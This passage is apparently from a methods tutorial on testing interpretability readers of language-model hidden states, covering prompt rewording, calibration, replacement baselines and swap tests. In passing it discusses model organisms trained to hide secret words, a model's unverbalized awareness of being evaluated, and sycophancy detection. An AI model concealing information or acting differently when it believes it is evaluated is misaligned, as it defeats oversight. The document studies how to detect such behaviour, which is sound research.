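Changing the wording moves the answer by 40 points, and changing the state moves it by 10. The overall average is 55%, so the averages for the two wordings are 20 points above and below it, and those for the two states are 5 points above and below it. Squaring these differences gives 400 for wording and 25 for state, so wording accounts for 94% of the variance between cells. The interaction is zero because the result is 10 points higher for A than for B under both wordings.

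This oracle's answers still depend partly on the states. A comparison between A and B comes out the same under both wordings, but a claim about either state alone does not, because most answers for both states are "yes" with the first wording and "no" with the second. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, therefore distinguishes error that reorders the items from error that also includes shifts of all scores up or down. If the second wording had produced 30% for A and 40% for B, even the comparison would depend on the wording. The average effect of the state would then be zero, and the difference between A and B would appear only in the interaction between state and wording.

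The number of answers the test needs depends on the noise. With 20 answers per cell, the 10-point difference between the states has a standard error of about 10 points, so the investigator could easily miss the difference. With 100 answers per cell, the standard error falls to about 4.5 points.

More answers do nothing about the wording, however. For S states, W wordings and R answers per cell, the variance of the overall average is

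σ²(state)/S + σ²(wording)/W + σ²(interaction)/(S·W) + σ²(noise)/(S·W·R)

R appears only in the last term, so ten thousand answers to one question give a very precise estimate of how the reader responds to that question but no information about how it responds to others.

In ordinary text tasks, the effect of wording can be small. Messing found that accuracy on a multiple-choice exam ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. When language models graded the safety of other models' replies, wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the final score, but the interaction between wording and grader contributed 12.4%. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a less demanding design that gives each item its own set of rewordings. Because no wording recurs across items, this design can't separate a general effect of wording from an interaction between wording and item.

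### Four changes that pass for rewording

Only neutral rewordings belong in this calculation. Reports of "prompt sensitivity" often mix them with three other changes, which test different things.

| Change | Example | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewording | "The official currency of" becomes "The national currency of" | The readout depends on phrasing |
| Leading question | "Why did the assistant answer with this?" becomes "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" | The reader may be agreeing with the question |
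| Order or coding of options | "Evaluation or deployment" becomes "deployment or evaluation" | The reader prefers a position or a letter |
| Misleading addition | "The official currency must be the shekel" | A false hint outweighs the state |

Li and colleagues tested neutral rewordings on their benchmark of factual questions. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote four variants of each question, and the two readers, LIT and Patchscopes, answered from the states at layer 15. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.4 percentage points for LIT and 1.4 for Patchscopes. Patchscopes had little accuracy to lose, so its smaller drop doesn't show that it is less sensitive to wording. In the main experiments, it was right only about 10% of the time at this layer, compared with about 61% for LIT.

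The effect also differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the origin of dishes, one variant, "The birthplace of", reduced accuracy by as much as 60%, presumably in relative terms, since LIT had scored only 30% on that task at layer 15. The paper prints two versions of the original question. If the original was "The country of origin for", the variant changed the meaning as well as the wording, because a city can be a birthplace but only a country counted as correct. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* treats a paraphrase that changes what the question measures as a different instrument and excludes its results from the wording term.

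A mean drop can also understate the effect of wording, because gains on some items cancel losses on others. Individual answers show more of the effect. For the fragment about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, LIT's answer for the currency was the coin itself under three wordings and the New Zealand dollar under the other two. Patchscopes' outputs never mentioned New Zealand and ranged from the Emirati dirham to the Dominican peso.

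Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLA verbalizers further to answer questions, which turned them into activation oracles, and found that "simple rewordings" shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. This shift probably includes the effect of leading questions, because in their example pair, shown in the second row of the table, one question is open and the other proposes an explanation and needs only a "yes". The researchers suspect that their training, on a single narrow set of questions, made the oracles more sensitive. An investigator can test for agreement with a leading question by asking an equally leading question about a rival explanation, such as "Did the assistant answer this way to save time?". An oracle that answers "yes" to both has probably taken its answer from the questions.

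The order of the options is easier to correct for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an activation oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asked again with the options reversed. Let d be the oracle's score for "evaluation" minus its score for "deployment". If the model's internal state contributes m to d, and the oracle favours whichever option comes last by k, then d is m − k in the first order and m + k in the second. The study used the average of the two, which is m. Half their difference is k. The correction works only if the oracle's preference for the last option is equally strong in both orders.

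Letters that stand for answers raise a similar problem. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied it in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by steering a model, which means adding a vector to its hidden states to change its answers. They built the vectors from questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters, so that A meant "normal", B "expected" and C "taboo". The vectors still shifted answers toward the old letters, by 3.07 on a log-probability scale, and slightly away from the intended meaning (−0.97). With the original letters, both effects had been 4.63 and could not be told apart. The result varied with the dataset, and on one set of moral judgments the meaning had the larger effect. An investigator whose oracle answers "A" or "B" can run the same check by swapping what the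 letters stand for.

Li and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into the question, either tentatively ("I think … but I'm not sure") or firmly ("must be"). Accuracy fell further than under neutral rewording, especially for LIT. Given the states from the coin fragment, LIT correctly answered the New Zealand dollar when the question tentatively suggested the forint, but answered the shekel when the question stated that firmly. It was less likely to repeat the wrong answer when the question concerned a well-known country such as the United States than a less common one such as Ukraine. This is consistent with LIT checking the suggested answer against its own knowledge as well as the state.

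### Repeating one question

Sampling many answers to the same question measures only the noise term, but their agreement can still serve as a measure of confidence. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this on secret-word models like the one that hid "tree". They tested each of four oracles on 6,000 cases, which combined 20 words, 100 prompts to the target model and three questions to the oracle.

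One measure of confidence was agreement: the oracle answered each question 20 times, and the share of the most common answer was the confidence. Another was the probability that the oracle assigned to its answer word in a single run. A confidence score is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure the gap, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

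calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The table also includes the accuracy of forced choice, in which the oracle scores all 20 candidate words instead of writing an answer.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Calibration error, agreement | Calibration error, word probability | Accuracy, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 5.7% | 25.5% | 65% |
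| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 14.7% | 13.1% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 17.7% | 3.7% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 55% |

On Qwen3 8B, agreement was much better calibrated than word probability (an error of 5.7% against 25.5%), but on Gemma 2 9B word probability was better calibrated. The error for agreement depends heavily on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. The table gives the agreement figures for a temperature of 1.0. At 1.5, the error for Gemma 2 9B fell from 17.7% to 5.4%. Because the share of matching answers depends partly on the sampling settings, an investigator has to tune them on cases with known answers, and five secret words were enough to do so.

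Even well-calibrated agreement applies only to questions like those tested. Torrielli and colleagues checked their ranking of confidence methods by drawing new random combinations of their words, prompts and questions, and the ranking held in almost every draw. But they had only three questions to draw from, so the check provides little evidence about how the oracles would respond to a fourth.

### Comparing free-text readouts

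Free text has no "yes" rate, so an investigator needs to measure how similar the texts are. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku, 2026) offers a useful example, although its vectors represent scientific papers and not hidden states. A separate network turns each vector into a small change to a language model's weights, and the modified model answers questions about the paper. Researchers can also average or mix the vectors and have the model describe the result.

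The researchers tested each vector with eight wordings of the same request, or four for longer abstracts. They measured how similar two outputs were by converting each output into a vector that represents its meaning and taking the cosine of the angle between those two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

| Output | Same item, different wordings | Different items, same wording |
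|---|---|---|
| Name of the field a group of papers shares | 0.787 | 0.463 |
| Short description of a mixture of two papers | 0.705 | 0.244 |
| Abstract of four to six sentences | 0.886 | 0.146 |

Both columns are needed to interpret the scores. A similarity of 0.705 is high compared with the 0.244 for descriptions of different mixtures. Counting identical texts would have been too strict, since no two wordings produced the same description of a mixture, while 51% of pairs of field names matched exactly. The comparison is also demanding, because a reader whose output depended only on the wording and not on the vector would score higher in the second column than in the first.

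One limit of the method is that field names may be stable across wordings partly because they are too coarse to distinguish one group of papers from the next. Seven groups within condensed matter, from electronic structure to magnetic ordering, all received the label "Condensed matter physics".

The same comparison works for the instructions given to a model that labels neurons or features. Paraphrasing the readout itself instead tests whether an explanation carries information outside its ordinary meaning.

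### Consistent answers that ignore the state

A reader can give the same answer to every paraphrase without using the hidden state. In the variance formula, its wording effect and state effect are both zero. In an extreme case, Torrielli and colleagues asked oracles to rate their own confidence from 0 to 100, and the Gemma 2 9B oracle wrote "100" on essentially every sample, although only 22% of its answers were right. Its ratings were almost perfectly consistent but contained no information about which answers were correct.

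A large state effect doesn't prove that the readout reports the target model's internal state either, because a reader that relies on text inversion also gives different answers for different inputs and the same answer to every paraphrase. The paraphrase test can show that the question did not determine the answer, but it can't show whether the answer reflects the model's internal state or only the text the model processed. Messing similarly distinguishes reliability, which repeated measurement can establish, from correctness, which needs an outside source of truth.

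### Wordings that bring out different parts of a state

A readout that changes with the question can still reflect the model's state, so the change alone is not a reason to dismiss it. For example, the state over the fifty-cent coin fragment may represent both the coin and the country. A question about "legal tender" could then produce the coin as the answer, and one about "monetary unit" the dollar, with both answers drawing on content in that state.

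Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, found a case in which some wordings failed to extract an answer that was certainly available. Qwen3 8B was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and usually recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Jo took 16 such replies and gave an activation oracle the states from the point where the model wrote its recommendation. Only the question to the oracle changed:

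| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

The last question names the options, so guessing could explain some of its success. When Jo asked the same question about states from unrelated texts, such as recipes and computer code, 19 of the oracle's 23 clear answers were "drive". This bias can't explain 11 correct answers of "walk", but it means that an answer of "drive" gives almost no information about the state. The states behind the correct answers came from tokens that spelled out the recommendation, so the experiment is no evidence of privileged information. It does show that a failure under one wording is weak evidence that a state lacks the answer, unless the same wording has succeeded on states known to contain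 it.

Forced choice also shows that the oracles had extracted more from the states than appeared in their written answers. In the secret-word study, nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates. The oracles wrote "secret" or "password" instead, often copying a word from the question. When given a forced choice in those same cases, they picked the right word between 32% and 48% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The list of candidates was identical for every state, so it can't have revealed which word was correct.

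### Questions that change the state

With a decoder, the investigator saves the hidden state before asking anything, so they can test every wording on the same state. This isn't possible with a self-report, because the question becomes part of the target model's input. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured the effect of the question in *Don't Ask*, using eight models and 100 conversations for each. They trained linear probes for four states, such as happy versus sad, and asked the models to rate the same states from 0 to 9.

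The researchers compared the probe's readings at the start of two replies, one to the rating question and one to an ordinary message. The rating question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply, with no mention of feelings, shifted it by the same amount. The ratings were also more closely related to the state after the question than before it. Where the relation was positive and statistically significant, the probe's reading after the question explained 13.6% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 2.0% for its reading before the question.

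Rewording a self-report question also changes the model's internal state, as does reframing the prompt in an injection experiment. An investigator can keep the preceding conversation fixed while changing the wording, and can compare different conversations under each wording. But if the answer changes with the wording, it may reflect a different state or a different reading of the same state.

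## Replacing the hidden state with nothing, an average, noise or another input's state

To test whether a reader uses the particular hidden state it received, an investigator replaces the state and keeps the reader and the question the same. If the score doesn't change, the reader didn't need that state to reach it. A text-only baseline instead measures what someone can answer without a hidden state, and rewording measures how much the answer depends on the question.

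Four replacements are common. We can see what each one removes by writing the hidden state for an input x as h(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the average state over many inputs and δ(x) is the difference between x's state and that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output of attention heads, which are components of a model's layers, in the same way.

| What the reader receives | Vector | Shared part | Part specific to x |
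|---|---|---|---|
| The real state | μ + δ(x) | Kept | Kept |
| Nothing, or zeros | 0 | Removed | Removed |
| The average state | μ | Kept | Removed |
| Random numbers | r | Removed | Removed |
| The state from another input | μ + δ(x′) | Kept | Exchanged for that of x′ |

Researchers learned much of what they know about these replacements from experiments that overwrite a component inside a running model to see what the component contributes. Overwriting the input to a reader raises similar problems.

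### An empty slot

The simplest replacement is to insert nothing, so that the reader receives only its prompt and an untouched placeholder. This removes all information about the input and leaves the reader's own knowledge and habits. Under this control, an oracle revealed censored facts about Tiananmen even though it had no state to read.

Inserting a vector of zeros differs from inserting nothing. Activation oracles can't use one, because their formula divides the inserted vector by its length, which would be zero. Other readout methods can accept zeros, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model component, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

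Both versions can mislead if the reader always received a state in training. Without one, it may refuse or answer in the wrong format, and score zero. The real state then looks informative even if any ordinary state would have produced the same answers.

### The average state

To build a mean-state baseline, the investigator runs the target model on many inputs, saves the states at one layer and token position, and averages them, leaving out the input under test. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averaged 20,000 samples separately for each token position. Mixing positions can distort the average because a few tokens, including the first token of every text, have states that can be ten to a hundred times as long as any other token's (*Deep Latents, Long Memory*, 2026). In a 100-token text, a state 100 times as long as the others contributes about as much to the average as all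 the rest combined. Scaling every state to the same length before averaging avoids this.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the average keeps what the inputs have in common and deletes what varies between them. The choice of inputs therefore determines what the control tests. A reader given the average over 1,000 film reviews can still correctly say "an informal film review in English", but a reader given the average over general web text can't. To test whether a readout goes beyond format and genre, an investigator should average over inputs that share both.

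However, the average may not resemble any real state. If half the users speak Russian and half speak Arabic, the reader might describe a bilingual user. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly distinguishes averaging the states from averaging their effects. A reader's response to the average state may differ from the average of its responses to the individual states.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* that a constant vector can also greatly improve a reader. They left Llama 3.1 8B unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which turns a vector h into αh + b before the model describes it. The number α and the vector b are the same for every h. They measured the loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the correct label. For one set of features, the loss was 4.83 without an adapter, 4.54 with α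 alone and 1.79 with α and b. Their best adapter reached 1.62, so adding b accounted for about 85% of the improvement.

The constant b may teach the model the style of the labels, but it may also move h into a range that the model can read, so the 85% doesn't mean that the model could do that much of the job without h. Running the model on b alone would help to separate these effects. The same kind of adapter, trained on vectors for Wikipedia topics, led to the correct topic 79% of the time, compared with 1% for the untrained reader. A constant alone could not achieve that, because it would produce the same descriptions for every topic. A mean-state baseline's score therefore depends on whether the measure rewards style or only the right content.

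### Fraction of variance explained

The standard score for natural language autoencoders has a mean-state baseline built in. The reconstructor turns a description into a vector ĥ, and the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − μ‖²)

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from guessing the average state for every input. Guessing the average therefore scores 0, a perfect reconstruction scores 1, and anything worse than the average scores below 0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after a first stage of training, in which the natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns from summaries of the text before each state, and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. An NLA trained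 only to imitate text summaries already gets about half of the final score, so a high FVE is not evidence of privileged information.

Scores similar to FVE can have a different zero point. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports an "explained variance" that divides by the average of ‖h‖² instead, and notes that this departs from the usual definition. If all states have length 1 and their average vector has length 0.8, a system that always returns that average scores 0.8² = 0.64 on this measure and 0 on FVE.

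The zero point also depends on which inputs supply μ. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested NLAs on fine-tuned versions of the models the NLAs were trained to describe. It calculated μ and the denominator once, from the original model's states on neutral prompts, to compare all the versions on one scale. A score of 0 therefore means the error is the same as from guessing the average state for neutral prompts. If the test prompts are all about one subject, a constant guess that represents that subject can score above 0 even though it doesn't distinguish between the prompts.

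Even a correctly centred score can be high when the reconstructions miss much of the content, if the hidden states vary mostly along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which extract features from hidden states. In DINOv2, an image model, a single direction accounted for 96.2% of the variance. The reconstructions missed 34.3% of the variance outside that direction, which is where most differences in content lie. But because that variance was only 3.8% of the total, they left just 1.3% of the total unexplained, an excellent score. The same could happen to an NLA if its target's states vary in this way.

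### An NLA that did worse than a constant

In 2026, researchers tested whether open NLAs could reveal how a model solves competition maths problems without writing out its working. They used about 900 problems from US middle schools and Hungarian high schools, had the target model answer immediately, and read the state at the last token before the answer. Their baseline was the average state over the problems, scaled to length 1. The scaling makes the comparison fair because the NLA's reconstructions all had length 1. Without it, the average of unit-length vectors would be shorter than 1, which alone would give it a smaller error than any unit-length constant.

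The NLA for Qwen2.5 7B reconstructed the states worse than this constant did. Qwen solved 39 of the 123 easiest problems, and the NLA beat the constant on only 10 of those 39. The reconstructions still carried some information about which problem the model was working on, even though the negative FVE would usually be taken to mean that the NLA's descriptions were useless.

The researchers found that much of the error was the same for every problem. They corrected it in three steps:

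1. They subtracted the average of all the reconstructions from each reconstruction.
2. They added the average of the real states.
3. They scaled the result back to length 1.

After this, the NLA beat the constant on more than three-quarters of the problems. A shared error can hide information. Suppose the states differ from their average by a squared distance of 0.2. An NLA captures half of this, leaving an error of 0.1, but all its reconstructions are also off by the same vector, which adds 0.3. Its FVE is 1 − 0.4/0.2 = −1. Without the shared error, it would be 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

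Leaving the test problem out of the averages made little difference, so the correction did not depend on having seen the answer. When the researchers instead searched for the best possible correction on 122 problems and applied it to the remaining one, the error rose to about twice that of the constant, worse than with no correction. The correction consists of 3,584 numbers, far too many to fit to 122 examples.

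The recovered information was also coarse. When the researchers changed only the key number in a problem, the reconstructions reflected almost none of the change. Qwen's NLA distinguished between problems to some extent but captured little about the numbers, which a report of the calculation would need.

### Random numbers and matching by size

For a random-state baseline, the investigator draws every number in the vector at random, usually from a normal distribution, and rescales the vector to the length of the real state:

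r′ = r · ‖h‖ / ‖r‖

Matching the vectors' lengths matters because length alone can change a readout. When Bauer and colleagues inserted states into their oracle more strongly, its score on tests for hallucination improved from 79% to 85%. Karvonen and colleagues' formula already adjusts for length. Pepper and colleagues found that the best length varies from vector to vector, so they generated six descriptions of each vector, scaling it to a different length each time, and selected among them. A fair comparison would give a random vector the same six attempts.

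A random vector can have the same length as a real state and still be unrealistic. Llama 3.1 8B's states have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that size the cosine between a random direction and any given state is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The random vector therefore contains almost none of μ, the part that all real states share. A reader may produce nonsense from it because it has never received such an input. If the reader does better with a real state than with a random vector, that doesn't show that it uses δ(x), since the whole advantage may come from the input being a real state.

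Covariance matching reduces the problem by drawing random vectors whose components vary together as those of real vectors do. Gao and colleagues used ten covariance-matched vectors for one part of their steering study. For their main results, they subtracted the average effect of five ordinary random vectors of matched length. A single random vector may have an unusually large or small effect, so it is better to use several. Vectors of equal length may also disturb the model to different degrees in experiments that inject a concept into a running model, so some researchers match them by their effect on the output instead.

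### A state from another input

In the shuffled-state baseline, the investigator gives the reader a state from a different input, taken from the same layer and the corresponding token, but keeps the original input's questions and correct answers. *The Hydra Effect* applies this method to model components and calls it probably the most principled of the four, because every replacement state occurred naturally. Bauer and colleagues built a similar check, the swap test, into an experimental training reward for oracles. It checks whether the oracle's answer changes when the states come from a meaningfully different context.

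Swapping in the state from another message is uninformative at tokens that come before the user's message begins. Each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the states there are identical for every message. An unchanged readout after such a swap therefore doesn't show that the reader ignores its input.

Shuffling can show which words a reader tends to produce whatever state it is given. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used 20 versions of each target model, each trained to hide a different secret word. They subtracted the original model's states from those of each version and gave the NLA the difference. For most versions, the NLA produced the correct word much more often than it produced that word for the other versions. But it produced "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" frequently for all versions, so a count of correct answers would have made these two words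 look like successes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested three secret words on four models. The NLAs produced the model's own word at 14% to 27% of token positions and another version's word at 2.8% at most, a gap too large to be explained by a tendency to produce certain words for any state.

The main weakness of shuffling is that the partner may be too similar to the original input or too different from it. If all the inputs are film reviews, the reader can still correctly answer "this is a film review" from the partner's state, so the baseline scores well on questions about genre. If the partner is an unrelated text, a reader given the original state can beat the baseline just by recognising the topic.

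Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, therefore chose partners on the same topic but with a different answer. "Alice lent Bob a book" might be paired with "Bob lent Alice a book". A separate language model had to say who lent the book, once from the NLA's description of the right sentence and once from its description of the partner. The score is

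separation = log (probability of the correct answer with the right description / probability with the partner's)

A description that mentions only a loan scores 0. During training, the separation rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, depending on the model. At first, the right description made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the partner's description did. Later, it made the correct answer three to eleven times as probable.

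Part of this ratio comes from the partner's description pointing to the wrong answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 with no description, 0.8 with the right description and 0.2 with the partner's, the ratio is 4, but the right description raises the probability by a factor of only 1.6 compared with no description. Lek and colleagues report the two parts separately. The test is also about the content of the source sentence, so text inversion could produce the whole result.

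The maths researchers ran a swap test that overturned what had looked like one of their best results. Some descriptions from the NLA for Gemma 3 27B seemed to show why the model had made a mistake. One problem asked for the smallest positive integer n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. Gemma answered 561 instead of 6, and the description mentioned Carmichael numbers, an unrelated class whose smallest member is 561. The researchers edited the description to refer to powers of two, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to Gemma's state. Gemma then answered 6.

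They repeated this for 65 problems whose descriptions contained something to correct. The vector made for a problem corrected the answer in 11 cases, and a vector made for a random other problem did so in 10. The vectors did not generally point in the same direction, so they probably did not share a general "avoid mistakes" component. Apparently, almost any vector was enough to move Gemma to the right answer in some of these cases. With only 65 problems, the test could have missed a small advantage for the right vector, but the corrected answers are not good evidence that the descriptions had identified the mistakes.

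### The floor and the normalised gain

A shuffled baseline can score above chance, so a raw score needs a correction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* addresses this in a test where a monitor, usually a language model, reads an NLA's description and ranks one true account of a conversation against eight false ones. The score is the share of false accounts that the monitor ranks below the true one, and guessing yields 0.5. But the researcher made the false accounts by editing the true one, and the edits might share a feature that lets the monitor pick out the true account without any evidence.

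To measure this, the study runs each monitor again on the same accounts but gives it the evidence from the next conversation in the list. The result is the shuffled-evidence floor. The normalised gain is the part of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With a score of 0.615 and a floor of 0.56, the gain is 0.055/0.44, or about 12%. If the floor were the chance level of 0.5, the same score would give a gain of 23%. A gain of 0 means that the right evidence helped no more than another input's evidence, and a negative gain means that it did worse.

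Dividing by the remaining distance makes monitors with different floors comparable, but it also magnifies noise when the floor is high. At a floor of 0.95, one extra percentage point counts as a 20% gain. Investigators should therefore report the score and the floor as well as the gain.

### How the choice of baseline can change the verdict

The test's result can depend heavily on what replaces the hidden state. In an invented example, an oracle has to name each user's first language from the hidden state at the last token of an English message. The 100 users include 40 native speakers of Russian and 15 each of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish. With the real states, the oracle names the right language for 46 users.

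| Replacement | What the oracle does | Correct | Normalised gain of the real states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty slot | Always answers "English" | 0 | 46% |
| Random numbers | Mostly writes nonsense | 5 | 43% |
| State from a random other message | Names the five languages in their usual proportions | 25 | 28% |
| Average state | Always answers "Russian" | 40 | 10% |
| State from a message on the same topic by a speaker of another language | Gives nearly the same answers as before | 44 | 4% |

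Replacing the state with an average shows that the oracle could score almost as well by always naming the most common language. An investigator who tried only an empty slot or random numbers would miss this and conclude that the oracle reads the user's language from the state. The average state also gives higher accuracy than the state from a random message, although neither contains information about the user, because repeating the most common answer raises accuracy.

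The last row suggests that most of the correct answers followed from the topic, such as a question about a Moscow suburb. The replacement can't show whether the target model or the oracle inferred the author's nationality from the topic. The target model may have represented the author of any message about Moscow as Russian, in which case the oracle reported the state correctly and the target was wrong about some users. Or the oracle may have recovered the topic from the state and guessed the nationality.

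### When the answer never changes

The clearest sign that a reader ignores the state is that it gives the same answer whatever state it receives. The oracle that answered "10" and "12" to arithmetic problems, even when the correct answer was −8369, came close to this. It gave these answers whether it received the states over the whole problem or only over the tokens that open the model's reply. Replacing one problem's states with another's would have made no visible difference.

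A constant answer doesn't prove that the state had no effect. Bauer and colleagues found this with oracles that usually answered "No". On one task, detecting sycophancy (where a model adopts the user's opinion to please them), the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. The researchers then compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" before choosing a word. In random pairs of one sycophantic and one ordinary case, the score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for the sycophantic case 83% of the time. The state had shifted the scores, but rarely enough to change the answer.

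The same could be true of the arithmetic oracle. The researchers acknowledge that the correct number may have ranked high among its candidate answers, and they did not test this rigorously. A test could compare the probability the oracle assigns to "−8369" when it receives the states from that problem with the probability when it receives states from another problem.

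## Keeping the words fixed and changing the layer, position, context or model

Replacing a hidden state with one from another input usually changes the topic, the wording and the model's internal state at once. If the readout changes too, the investigator can't tell which of these differences the reader picked up. In a swap test, the investigator asks the reader the same question and changes only one thing about where the state comes from, such as the layer or the context.

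Four things determine a hidden state h: the model M, the text x up to the reading point, the token position t and the layer ℓ. If R is the reader and q the question, then

readout = R(q, h(M, x, t, ℓ))

Each swap changes one of the four and comes with a prediction:

| Swap | What stays the same | Example of a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The tokens at the reading point, the layer and the model | If an edit changes why the model is about to correct itself, the readout gives the new reason |
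| Layer | The whole text, the position and the model | The readout names an injected concept only from the injection layer upwards |
| Position | The whole text, the layer and the model | The readout doesn't mention a tool's result before the tool has returned it |
| Model | The whole text, the position and the layer | The readout names whichever word each version of the model has learned to hide |

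The investigator has to write down the prediction before the test, because it is easy to get some change in the readout. Almost any swap alters the numbers in the state, and a reader that samples its answers can describe the same state in two different ways. A predicted change from one specific answer to another is much less likely to happen by accident.

### The same words after different contexts

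*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* used a context swap to test whether an oracle can detect that a problem lacks necessary information. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems. In one pair, the complete version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete version gave only its floor area. They had the target model reason about both versions and collected 54 neutral phrases that appeared in its reasoning about both, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle then read the target model's states over each phrase in both contexts.

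The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing, and because the classifications matched, it must have done so about equally often for the incomplete problems. Yet it never correctly identified the missing information, which is consistent with the other figures if a correct identification required naming what was missing, such as the pool's width. Either way, its reports of missing information did not distinguish incomplete problems from complete ones.

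This result could mean that the oracle ignores the state, or that the target model never registered the gap. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the test for their own benchmark, describe its cases as ones in which the model lacks a key fact without recognising this. If the model proceeded as though it had the pool's width, an accurate oracle should give the same answer in both contexts. The phrases may also have been too short. On a different task, explaining why a model is about to backtrack, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last token's state and 2.10 when given the states of the last 50 tokens.

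A second experiment in *Current Activation Oracles* changed the context by editing the model's reasoning:

1. The researchers took cases in which the oracle had correctly explained why the model was about to backtrack.
2. They introduced a different mistake earlier in the reasoning, to give the model a different reason to backtrack.
3. They kept the tokens at the reading point the same, for example ". Wait,".
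4. They asked the oracle again and checked whether its explanation followed the edit.

The second step often failed, because the model stopped backtracking or backtracked for a reason unrelated to the edit. The researchers examined 15 edited cases from mathematics, logic and physics. Every time the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it was reading. In one case, the model had confirmed that 17 × 23 = 391 with the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and the edit made it check the last digit instead. The oracle's explanation moved from algebraic identities to digit checking, as predicted, but the words "units digit" came directly before the tokens it was reading, ". Wait,".

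The tokens at the reading point were identical, so the oracle was using more than those tokens. A context swap holds only a few words constant, though, and the states over those words carry information about everything before them, so the oracle may still have been recovering the earlier text (text inversion). An investigator can make this harder by keeping a long identical passage between the edit and the reading point. An investigator can also give both full contexts to a text-only reader. If its answers change in the same way as the oracle's, the swap gives no evidence of privileged information.

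Bauer and colleagues turned the context swap into a standard task called "Not Just Reading Tokens", one of 11 in their benchmark, AObench. The oracle receives states from the same tokens in different contexts, and the task checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. They report a significant improvement on this task after changing how they trained their oracles. The overall benchmark score, adjusted for guessing, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The largest single gain, which brought the score to 0.310, came from replacing the training questions with ones about what the model would write next in its reasoning.

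Bauer and colleagues call "Not Just Reading Tokens" a relatively clean test of whether an oracle uses the states. It is cleaner than testing accuracy on a single context, but answers can differ without being right, and an oracle that invents details will also give varying answers. If its answers differ in 50% of pairs from two contexts and in 40% of pairs sampled twice from one state, only ten percentage points can come from the context. An oracle could also score well by recovering the preceding text from the states and answering from that text. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks with the preceding text in place of the states, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider that one run strong evidence, but such a model could also pass the test, because its input differs between the contexts too.

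### Reading a different layer

Swapping the layer leaves the text unchanged, so a difference in wording can't explain a change in the readout. But the readout may change because the reader has learned to read only certain layers.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an NLA on states from layer 24 of Qwen3 8B and then gave it states from other layers. In models that had each learned to hide a secret word, the NLA revealed six of the words (snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag) more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. When they injected a concept at layer 12, the NLA named it more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

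The reader did better on earlier layers than on the layer it was trained on, which suggests that the earlier states held these words in a form that was easier to read. An investigator who read only layer 24 might have concluded that the model did not represent the secret word. But the study reports this pattern for only six of its 20 secret words, so earlier layers aren't better in general.

The layers below 12 also serve as a control. They run before the experimenter adds the vector, so their states are the same as in a run without it. If a reader names the concept from layer 8 more often with the injection than without it, something is wrong with the experiment.

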